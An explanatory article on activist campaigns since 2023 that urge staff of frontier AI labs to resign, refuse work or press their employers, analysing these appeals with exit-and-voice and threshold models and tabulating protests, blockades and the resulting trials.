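# Protest campaigns urging employees of frontier AI labs to quit or refuse work

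## The protest groups and what they ask of employees

Since 2023, activist groups have protested, mostly in San Francisco and London, outside the offices of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence. They want governments or chief executives to halt that work, temporarily or permanently. Some protesters have also asked employees to resign, decline certain projects or press their employers from within.

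The protests usually target three frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Marchers have also stopped at Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Many of them fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI openly aims to build AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in a press release by Stop AI, 2025).

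### The fear of extinction, and the choice of offices

The case for expecting human extinction starts from the fact that nobody has shown how to ensure that a system more intelligent than its makers will keep to the aims they gave it. PauseAI calls this an "unsolved research problem" in a flyer. Stop AI argues in its proposal that an AI that outperformed the best human AI researchers could redesign itself, the improved version could do so again, and people would soon share the planet with something far more capable than they are. Humans have wiped out many less intelligent species, and Stop AI argues that a superintelligence with a goal incompatible with human survival could do the same to humans. It concludes that nobody should ever build AGI, because no experiment could prove that it will stay safe forever. But no experiment can prove that about any technology, so the case for a ban still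 depends on how likely the disaster is.

Estimates of that likelihood are opinions about an unprecedented event. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told PauseAI (2026) that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building a superintelligence. Stop AI's press release gives 19 percent, from a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Campaigners chose both figures, but the worry extends well beyond them. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". PauseAI's American sister organization quoted that line in *Nationwide Action Workshop* when it recruited volunteers to contact Congress.

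Lobbying of that kind is closer to the groups' stated goals than a rally on a sidewalk. In October 2024, PauseAI published a proposal that depends on an international treaty, reasoning that no company or country will risk its competitive position by stopping alone for long (PauseAI, 2024). The groups protest at offices for more practical reasons. Several labs have offices in San Francisco, so a march can reach three of them in an afternoon. Stop AI thinks a small group could halt development outright by repeatedly barricading entrances. Protesters at an office also meet the people who do the work. VentureBeat described a crowd gathering outside OpenAI in February 2024 as employees were leaving for the day, and Stop AI scheduled its July 2025 protest there for the same hours.

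### From PauseAI to Stop the AI Race

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces the group's name to the letter and reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder.

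In 2024, PauseAI proposed a pause under which every member state of the United Nations would sign a treaty creating an agency, like the one that oversees nuclear energy, to approve or refuse large training runs. The restriction would cover any model with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and any model that its developers expect to surpass GPT-4. The pause would last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI concedes that this may never happen, which would make the pause permanent.

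Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organization. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank before the 2023 letter led her to take up the subject. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she calls for a "global indefinite pause".

Elmore worked with No AGI, headed by Sam Kirchner, on the February 2024 protest at OpenAI. Both wanted to halt AGI, but Elmore would accept it once it was safe, while Kirchner opposed it altogether. He preferred research on emulating whole human brains, and he objected to AGI partly because he thought people would lose the meaning they find in work. No AGI may not have been much of an organization. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as an informal social media hashtag from which Stop AI grew.

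Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI, but Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." By her account, they wanted civil disobedience, the open and nonviolent breaking of laws, which PauseAI explicitly rejects. In May 2024, PauseAI's leaders told Wired that they were not considering sit-ins near AI offices (reproduced in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*). Elmore called PauseAI's methods "very moderate".

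Stop AI's goal is also harder. It wants governments to shut down all work on general-purpose models at GPT-4's level or above, destroy existing ones and ban them permanently. It hopes to draw 3.5 percent of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from Erica Chenoweth's research on nonviolent resistance. That research concerned the overthrow of tyrannical governments, so it provides little evidence about how many people it takes to ban a technology. The group's signature tactic is the blockade, a protest that physically obstructs an office entrance, usually at the risk of arrest. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a forum post defending the group, describes the blockades as a way to stop OpenAI's harms and show a worried public that it can act. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025, the year Kirchner disappeared, and that it remains committed to nonviolence.

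QuitGPT, by contrast, urges users to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) describes the campaign as decentralized and dates its rise to early February 2026. A mirrored copy of QuitGPT's website describes the organizers as "democracy activists" worried about AI companies' part in the rise of authoritarianism in the United States. The campaign also took up autonomous weapons and mass surveillance when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. In the newsletter interview *Raving Against the Machine*, one organizer said, "we are not an anti-AI movement". Consistent with this, the campaign recommended Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as replacements, according to Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026).

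Stop the AI Race, for which Michaël Trazzi is an organizer and spokesman, marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on March 21, 2026. Its one demand is a conditional pause. On its event page, the group asks each chief executive to promise publicly to halt work on frontier models once all rival labs worldwide have credibly agreed to do the same, with verification by independent auditors (Stop The AI Race, 2026). The idea predates the group, since PauseAI (2024) urged companies to be "vocal about supporting a pause in principle" before the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Sloan, a writer who joined a later march, liked the demand because the companies could conceivably meet it. The organizers claim some success already. They asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, about such a pause in September 2025, and in January 2026 he said he would be open to one, though they offer no evidence that the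 protest influenced him.

Protests often combine existential and military concerns. In 2024, PauseAI demanded that OpenAI give up military clients after the company deleted a ban on military uses from its policy. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that people at a QuitGPT protest outside OpenAI in March 2026 talked about billionaires, data centers and killer robots, and that David Krueger, a computer science professor, warned there that AI "will kill everybody". *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026) lists people from both PauseAI and QuitGPT in the coalition for the march later that month. The campaigns' messages were not always consistent. That March, an Anthropic employee could have seen one campaign send customers to her company and another hold a rally outside its office.

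### Five different requests

News reports tend to combine several different requests. VentureBeat wrote that the protesters of February 2024 were "openly pleading with OpenAI engineers to quit their work" on systems like ChatGPT. An engineer could comply by resigning or by asking to transfer to another team. In its official announcement, PauseAI (2024) demanded that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon, but did not ask engineers to resign or transfer.

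That May, about a dozen people rallied outside OpenAI, where KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported signs reading "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience." At the QuitGPT protest in March 2026, protesters chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked it on the street. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organization in protest "exit". Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Safety Team's Departure is a Fire Alarm* recounts one such exit in 2024, when Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left OpenAI and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

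PauseAI's standing advice to people in the industry is to refuse certain work, not to resign. The list for them in PauseAI's *Take action* begins "Don't work towards superintelligence" and includes a request that anyone with an idea for making AI systems ten times faster not build it, spread it or talk about it. Refusal means staying employed but declining particular work, as an engineer would if she stayed at OpenAI but turned down a military project. At a frontier lab, this may differ little from resigning in practice, because a researcher whose whole team works on more capable models would have little else to do if she refused that work.

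The same list continues with "Talk to your management and colleagues about the risks" and asks readers to get their organization to take an official position. Hirschman calls staying and pressing for change "voice", as when a researcher objects to a model's release in a meeting with her manager. Inside organizing is collective action by current employees, such as petitions, open letters and coordinated requests to management. More than 900 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter against Pentagon surveillance, according to Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* (2026). Employees also petition the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 lab employees support "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that urges Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI. Outsiders have suggested stronger forms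 of organizing. When the forum post *Do you work at an AI lab* begged lab staff to quit, some readers replied that staff should strike or form a union instead.

Employees can warn the public whether they stay or leave, and Leike did so as he left. *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* reproduces Reichstadter's statement from his hunger strike outside the company in September 2025. He called on Anthropic's "management, directors and employees" to stop what they were doing, do all they could to end the race, and "ensure that our society is made aware of the urgent and extreme danger". PauseAI more gently suggests that established safety researchers "consider more public communication" and add their names to calls for a pause.

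The promise of a conditional pause is a different sort of request, because only a chief executive can grant it. Trazzi's statement outside Google DeepMind that same month, reposted in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), could easily be mistaken for an appeal to staff, because it began by calling on managers, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race. But his one concrete request was to Hassabis, whom he asked to say publicly that DeepMind "will halt the development of frontier AI models" if the other major companies agree to do so. Employees could help by urging Hassabis to say this, which would be voice, but Trazzi did not explicitly ask them to.

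### Protests that asked nothing of the staff

Many protests outside AI labs asked nothing of employees. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported on a demonstration where Stop AI members planned to sit in front of OpenAI's doors and demanded the company's closure and a government ban on AGI. Stop AI's July 2025 press release made the same two demands and gave employees no instructions. In February 2026, PauseAI and its partners marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta with demands for the chief executives and the British government. Stop the AI Race addressed the request in its March 2026 march announcement to Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Campbell's (2026) local television report, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, gives the same demand. The group's notice for a second march (Stop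 The AI Race, 2026) again addressed only chief executives.

Protesters' signs can differ from the organizers' formal requests. "Quit your job at OpenAI" signs appeared during a day of protests in thirteen countries, which TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) covered. PauseAI's published requests for that day were addressed to policymakers, companies and people invited to the Seoul summit. An announcement is good evidence of what a group formally wanted, but a reporter's notes better show what an employee walking past would have seen. A count of protests that urged staff to resign will be higher if it is based on the notes.

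Stop the AI Race eventually addressed employees too. On his forum page, Trazzi announced a march from OpenAI to Anthropic to San Francisco's City Hall and invited AI company staff to join, though he did not ask them to quit their jobs. The marchers would call on the mayor and the city's board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development within the city.

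## How an appeal to employees is supposed to work

A protest outside a lab changes the company's work only if someone inside the company, or someone it depends on, acts differently. Campaigners can hope that employees will leave, that employees will argue inside the company, that potential recruits will stay away, or that press coverage will embarrass the managers. Success at one of these can undermine another, since an engineer who resigns can no longer object in meetings.

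### Four routes from the sidewalk to the lab

Resignations hurt a lab when they remove skills that few people have. For an appeal to achieve this, employees must notice it, believe it and accept a loss of income. The lab must then struggle to replace them, and they must not take the same job at a rival. The financial loss can be large. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that the work was dangerous. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been there four months, and employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares. Whatever prompted him to leave, most people in his position would have had a clear reason to wait. He also said he was leaving the industry altogether, as reported in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so his skills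 did not go to a rival.

The forum post *Do you work at an AI lab* tries to make leaving look easy. It supplies a ready-made resignation email, assures readers they will easily find other work, "maybe for less pay", and offers to help anyone who has trouble.

Arguing inside the company is less demanding for each employee than quitting or refusing work. It works only if staff already take the risk seriously and are free enough to discuss it at work, and if managers would rather make concessions than let the dispute continue. A protest can start that argument. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi used this reasoning online to explain why it made sense for Guido Reichstadter to hold his hunger strike outside Anthropic. He argued that many of Anthropic's employees cared about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start more internal debate there than at a company that cared less. He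 thought that if security guards removed Reichstadter, that would also cause more argument at Anthropic than at OpenAI. He agreed, though, that Anthropic was the more safety-conscious company and that, at first glance, protesters should go to the most reckless one. As a precedent, he cited SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, over which he believed Anthropic had been pressured mainly by Amazon, a large investor, and by safety-conscious employees.

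Trazzi's other reasons concerned the managers. Dario Amodei had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI and would look inconsistent if his company treated a hunger striker badly. Trazzi thought Anthropic's leaders were much more likely than OpenAI's to agree to a meeting. OpenAI would probably have removed Reichstadter sooner, because Stop AI's members had already chained themselves up there. A hunger strike that began at Anthropic might also spread to other labs.

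These were predictions, and Trazzi gave no source for his account of SB 1047. His central point is also weaker for employees who care about safety, because they have often heard the case against their employer and worked out an answer to it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, published a long essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), that addresses the objections to working there one at a time. A protester who raised the same objections would have told him little new. One reader of *Do you work at an AI lab* also objected to its tone, complaining that it treated lab staff as people who secretly agreed and were lying to themselves, which is irritating to hear and often false.

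Recruits may be easier to persuade than employees, since they have no shares to forfeit and no colleagues to leave behind. Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of large models, spent several months choosing between a job at Anthropic, founding a security nonprofit, and a university post. He explains in *Career update* that he chose Anthropic mainly because he expected to have the most impact in the near term at a company that trains large models. To deter him, a campaign would have had to reach him during those months and weaken that belief. It would also have to deter enough people like him to leave the lab short of good candidates. That is hard to do when the jobs offer high pay and prestige, both of which the careers adviser 80,000 Hours lists among the attractions in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*

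The recruits who stay away will tend to be the most worried ones, and less worried people will take their places. Carlsmith's essay gives a reason not to regret this too much, since he acknowledges a real concern that Anthropic already absorbs too much AI safety talent, some of which might do more good in nonprofits or government.

Press coverage puts outside pressure on managers only if reporters describe the demand as well as the spectacle, and managers fear how customers, regulators or their own staff will react. One sceptic, commenting on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, reasoned that a hunger strike can either draw public attention or coerce its target. He ruled out coercion and expected attention only from people who already agreed. *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* (Trazzi, 2026) has since cited articles in The Verge and The Telegraph and a report on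 Sky News. That coverage counts against the sceptic's prediction about attention, but it isn't evidence that any manager felt pressure.

A resignation can attract far more notice than a rally. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios more cautiously reported 115 million views, which can include many by the same person. If a protest persuaded one employee to leave and publicly explain why, the publicity might matter more to the lab than the vacancy.

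### The argument for quitting, premise by premise

Appeals to resign seldom spell out their reasoning. Set out in full, it needs four premises:

1. The work is gravely dangerous.
2. The employee contributes to it.
3. Her leaving would reduce the danger.
4. She has no better use for her position.

Anyone who accepts all four claims has a strong reason to leave. Many of the staff who have publicly explained why they stay accept that the work is dangerous but dispute a later claim.

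Carlsmith puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic could play an important part in the disaster. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The Next Web notes that this is a personal estimate and that some serious researchers put the figure at effectively zero. An employee who agrees with those researchers can dismiss the appeal at once, and nobody knows how many employees do. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* claims that Coxon is "in the majority", but its evidence is a short list of researchers who chose to speak up, and they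 are a poor sample of a company's staff.

Whether an employee contributes to the danger depends partly on her job. Coxon contributed directly, because he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its general abilities from vast amounts of data. Koehler and the 80,000 Hours team (2023) judged in their guide that the vast majority of roles at frontier companies probably speed up AI progress, including many outside research and engineering. Carlsmith replies that people should judge a job by its own effects. He believes Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Even if the company were harmful overall, he would still think it right for some people to do safety work there. So a protester who convinced him that Anthropic was harmful would still have to show that his own work was harmful. He concedes that any safety researcher may contribute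 to the danger by joining, because joining signals an endorsement that could earn the company more trust than it deserves. He wrote his essay partly to limit that effect.

One objection to the claim that leaving would reduce the danger is that the lab would hire someone less cautious. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab*, who thought AI more likely than not to kill everyone, argued that whoever took the vacant job would probably be almost as good at the research and care far less about the risk. This is plausible for a lab with many applicants. It is weaker where experts are scarce, because a lab that hires a replacement from a rival leaves the rival with a vacancy. The objection also weakens some arguments for staying, since a safety researcher whom the lab could easily replace with someone equally careful adds little by remaining.

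The other objection concerns the race between companies. Coxon said that researchers inside the labs see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Fortune (2026) describes similar reasoning behind Anthropic's strategy: no rival will act as responsibly, so Anthropic has the best chance of building powerful AI safely. Carlsmith writes that the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence is that someone else may do so anyway. Coxon answered that private companies should not make that decision alone.

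The race between labs is a poor reason for one engineer to keep her job, though it explains why a whole company might refuse to stop by itself. A single resignation is unlikely to give another lab the lead, and an employee cannot consistently believe both that her departure would change nothing and that it would let a more reckless lab win.

The remaining dispute is over how employees could make better use of their position. The commenter who raised the replacement problem wanted worried employees to stay until many of them could together press their bosses for a pause. Carlsmith mentions that a lab is also well placed to set an example in testing models for danger, share evidence of danger credibly and support suitable regulation. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. A reader asked him what conditions would make that right, and quoted an answer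 that Holden Karnofsky, his colleague at Anthropic, had given to a similar question. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, declined to name a level of capability at which he would stop, but said he would want no part of a very powerful system that showed concrete signs of malice. In unclear cases he would ask what a pause could achieve, since it might rouse governments and other companies, or people might laugh and carry on racing. That is a reasonable way to run a company in an unprecedented situation, but it means that an employee who stays in order to act at the critical moment may never be sure that the moment has arrived.

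Money makes an employee's judgment harder to trust. Carlsmith planned to accept Anthropic shares and reconsider later, though he admitted that they create a conflict of interest. An Anthropic employee who holds shares told him that they had almost no effect on his own decisions. Another commenter replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. The employee had considered giving all his shares away or never taking them, mainly so that at least one member of staff would be visibly free of this bias. According to a separate comment, owning shares can also help an employee argue for caution, because colleagues who hold shares may find him more persuasive if he too stands to lose money.

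An employee who rejects the call to quit can still agree to press for a conditional pause, which she could do without giving up her job. The fear of losing the race gives her little reason to oppose such a pause, since rivals would have to stop too. Carlsmith supports global restraint of this general kind and says Anthropic should be ready to take part, although he does not discuss the protesters' demand.

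### When leaving weakens dissent

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman argued that exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) may compete for the same people. The customers who care most about quality would complain most effectively when a company's products get worse, but they tend to leave early, and managers are left with customers who mind less.

An appeal to resign could remove a lab's strongest internal critics. The employees most likely to heed it are those who believe the work is dangerous and would make sacrifices to stop it, and they would also have pressed hardest for change from inside. If a lab has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom regularly challenge management over safety, and 10 of those 50 resign, it loses 1 percent of its workforce and 20 percent of its internal critics. The Algorithmic Bridge expects a similar loss even without protests, arguing that as worried researchers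 conclude that their work is not lowering the risk, "the natural evolution of this group is to disappear."

But people can speak out publicly when they leave, and then exit and voice may reinforce each other. Coxon's departure prompted people who stayed to speak. Hubinger made a blunt public statement the day after Coxon's, and Fortune reports that two current Anthropic employees confirmed some of what Coxon had said. A manager also has more reason to listen to a complaint from a researcher who might leave. Some people try voice first and then exit. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) recounts how Alexander Turner looked for the most effective way to challenge Google's sales of cloud services to agencies of the Department of Homeland Security before he resigned.

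Hirschman later qualified his account of voice. He had treated speaking up as a chore that people try to minimize. The protests of 1970, after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State, reminded him that people can find voice fulfilling and seek it out. If a demonstration outside a lab had that effect on employees, they would argue more inside it. But the 1970 protests were part of a national upheaval, and a few dozen people on a San Francisco sidewalk may not have the same effect.

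### How a protest might reveal hidden agreement

Some employees may agree with the protesters but stay silent because they expect to be alone. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter considers decisions in which what each person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others have already acted. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others he would have to see join before he joined too. At that point, joining begins to benefit him more than it harms him. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but he also applies the idea to strikes. Being one of only a few strikers is risky, so he expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. A researcher waiting for shares to vest is in a similar position to a teacher without tenure.

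He imagines 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot unprompted, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If he replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, the same window breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant.

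In Granovetter's notation, r(t) is the proportion that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the proportion of people whose threshold is x or lower. Everybody whose threshold has been reached joins in the next period, so

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and the process stops when it reaches a value of r for which F(r) = r. In the altered crowd that happens at 1 percent, because only one person in the hundred has a threshold of 1 or lower.

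Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. Similarly, a lab's staff may be close to a walkout even if none follows a protest, and a small action by a few employees does not show that many others are ready to join.

Real groups are probably less sensitive to small changes than this example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a little randomness to individual behavior in the model can reduce that sensitivity. In the altered crowd, for example, two people now have a threshold of 2. If either joined on impulse after seeing one rioter, the other would follow, then the person with threshold 3, and so on until everyone was rioting.

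Granovetter takes people's preferences as given and assumes that they can see who has joined. A protest could help make the second assumption true by giving employees a chance to show one another where they stand. A researcher who talks with marchers in front of her colleagues may show them a view they didn't know she held, which a private conversation would not do. The marchers themselves may have little influence, since an employee who fears for her job will look at what her coworkers do.

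So many lab employees have signed the Pacing the Frontier petition that concern about AI is no longer very well hidden. Amodei signed it too, according to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'*. His signature made it safer for his staff to sign, so colleagues can infer little from an employee's signature about whether she would defy him. The only new thing protests could reveal is how many employees would take a step that management opposes.

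### An illustration in numbers

A rough calculation shows how many steps lie between a protest and a single action by an employee. The figures are invented for illustration. Take a lab with 4,500 staff, and suppose that half of them notice a protest, 2 percent of those talk to a protester, 10 percent of those change their minds, and 10 percent of those then act, whether by resigning, refusing work or objecting to management:

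4,500 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.45

So, on average, 2,250 people notice, 45 talk, 4.5 change their minds and 0.45 act. Each of the 45 who talk has a 1 percent chance of acting, so there is about a 36 percent chance that at least one of them does.

Because the calculation is a simple product, doubling any of the percentages doubles the result. They differ in how far they could rise.

| Assumption | Value used | If it rose to 100% and nothing else changed |
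|---|---|---|
| Staff who notice the protest | 50% | 0.9 people act |
| Those who notice and talk to a protester | 2% | 22.5 people act |
| Those who talk and change their minds | 10% | 4.5 people act |
| Those who change their minds and act | 10% | 4.5 people act |

The result therefore depends most on what share of the employees who notice a protest talk to a protester. A louder protest that every employee noticed would produce less than one action on average, while one that drew a fifth of the people who noticed it into conversation would produce 4.5. This also bears on Trazzi's case for Anthropic. If employees debate the protest among themselves, they may change their minds without meeting a protester, which removes the step that the smallest share of people get through.

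Errors in the guesses compound. If the rates for talking, changing one's mind and acting were all three times higher, about 12 people would act. If all three were a third as high, it would take about 60 such protests to get one person to act. The calculation also assumes that employees decide alone. In Granovetter's first crowd, one person's action leads 99 others to act, while in his second crowd it leads no one else to act.

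## Protests and blockades outside lab offices since 2023

The table covers eighteen protests, marches and blockades at AI companies' offices between May 2023 and November 2026, excluding hunger strikes. Journalists reported an appeal to quit at four of them. "None reported" means that press accounts mention no such appeal, though one may have appeared on a sign that journalists didn't notice.

| Date | Place | Organizer | Turnout, and who counted | Request to employees | Arrests | Company response |
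|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | PauseAI | No count found | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Sept 2023 | Meta, San Francisco | Holly Elmore | No count found | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Feb 12, 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | PauseAI, No AGI | Dozens (reporter) | Quit work on advanced AI | None reported | None reported |
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | PauseAI | About 12 (reporter) | "Quit your job at OpenAI" | None reported | No reply to press |
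| Oct 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Stop AI | No count found | None reported | Number unclear | None reported |
| Feb 22, 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Stop AI | At least 6 expected to block doors (organizer) | None reported | 3 | Called police; no comment to press |
| June 30, 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | About 60 (press) | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Late Feb 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, London | PauseAI and partners | Up to 500 (organizers) | None reported | None reported | None reported |
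| March 3, 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | QuitGPT | About 36 (one outlet); 50 to 75 (another) | "Quit your job" | None reported | No reply to press |
| March 21, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 (organizer) | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| July 11, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 400 (press); "hundreds" (reporter present) | None reported | None reported | No direct answer to demand |
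| Aug 10, 2026 | OpenAI, Washington | Students | 13 (press) | None reported | 13 | None reported |
| Aug 14, 2026 | OpenAI, Bellevue | QuitGPT and four other groups | No count found | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Sept 17, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Dozens (press) | Leave and push for international limits | None reported | None reported |
| Oct 20, 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Irreplaceable | About 24 (reporter) | None reported | None reported | None reported |
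| Nov 14, 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 150 (news agency) | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Nov 17, 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Stop AI | No count found | None reported | None reported | No immediate reply to press |
| Nov 19, 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Ban RSI, Stop AI | Over 100 (reporters); about 36 by 11 a.m. (another outlet) | None reported | 4 | None reported |

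The list leans towards events that were large, dramatic or well publicized, since small regular gatherings seldom make the news. Stop AI, for example, was holding a monthly protest by late 2025, according to KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025).

### The first rallies

The 2023 protests addressed companies rather than their employees. PauseAI held its first protest outside a Microsoft lobbying office, which probably had few engineers. That September, Holly Elmore led a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office against the company's publication of its models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run them. She objected that nobody can recall a model after its release. Engineers might have agreed with her, but management decided whether to publish the weights.

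On the evening of Monday, February 12, 2024, protesters appealed to OpenAI's engineers as they were going home. OpenAI's change of policy on military work the month before had prompted the protest, and the organizers treated it as evidence about the company's character. They argued in the event description that nobody could trust OpenAI if it could revise its ethical limits "out of convenience". As another example, Elmore told VentureBeat that Sam Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, but in November it turned out that it could not. This argument could appeal to engineers who thought extinction far-fetched, because they might still have joined OpenAI believing that it would keep to its rules.

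Turnout was lower at the May 13 rally, part of PauseAI's international day of protest before the Seoul summit. KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* put the San Francisco crowd at about a dozen. They stood outside on a Monday morning while OpenAI presented a new model online that could talk and read a person's mood from their face. One sign read "Quit your job at OpenAI" and another read "When in doubt, pause."

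The requests on the two signs differed, and PauseAI's spokesman, Liron Shapira, defended only the pause. He wanted more research before anyone built more powerful models. PauseAI did not object to routine AI products, so an engineer who maintained one could have complied with its policy without resigning. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, said that only the people in the room at Seoul had the power to stop the race. If he was right, an engineer's resignation could do little more than express disapproval.

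### Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI

Stop AI announced a blockade of OpenAI's entrance gate for noon on October 21, 2024. Its members planned to sit there until police arrested them, return when released, and repeat this until a court kept them in custody. They would then plead necessity at trial, a defense that excuses illegal conduct meant to prevent a more serious harm. They hoped an acquittal would leave them free to keep blocking doors, although one jury's verdict does not bind the next.

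Accounts of the 2024 blockades give few details. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) dates the first arrests of Stop AI members to that year but doesn't give the number of arrests. KALW reported in November 2025 that three members had chained themselves to OpenAI's doors "last year", but this sounds so similar to the February 2025 blockade that the year may be wrong.

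Stop AI expected at least six people to risk arrest at its protest on Saturday, February 22, 2025. Police arrested three for trespassing, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report that KTVU cited. The most detailed account is the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, though the prosecution had an interest in stressing the disruption. It reports that protesters chained and padlocked the front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. When they refused, the police cited them and cut the chain.

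Some protesters also wanted a further investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had publicly accused the company of breaking copyright law. The county medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide.

None of these accounts mentions a request to OpenAI's staff. The blockade was on a Saturday, so the chain probably kept few of them from working. Stop AI's theory was that a company has to stop work if its employees cannot get in, whether or not they agree with the protest. But three people blocked the door only until the police cut the chain. To halt a company that way, Stop AI would have needed many more volunteers, or employees willing to stay away.

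### The subpoena and the trial

Prosecutors charged the protesters with misdemeanors. Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*, an aggregator's summary of other outlets' reporting, names three defendants: Stop AI founders Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who had also been a labor organizer at City College of San Francisco.

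The defense wanted Altman as a witness. On November 3, 2025, he was on stage at a San Francisco theater with the basketball coach Steve Kerr when an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office jumped up and said he had a subpoena for Altman. The Express Tribune reports that the moderator blocked the investigator's way, security led him off and theater staff took the document. In a statement that Futurism reproduced, a spokeswoman for the Public Defender's Office said its investigators had already tried to serve Altman at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal. Stop AI claimed responsibility on social media.

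The subpoena brought the group news coverage, but Altman did not appear in court. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that a judge had quashed it in December and that her lawyers hoped to issue another. Meanwhile, police arrested Reichstadter again outside OpenAI. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that they booked him into the county jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay off the company's premises.

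In 2026, Kaufmyn became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. About 20 members gathered on the steps of City Hall an hour before her first court appearance, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. She explained the blockade by quoting Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us." She expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the necessity defense.

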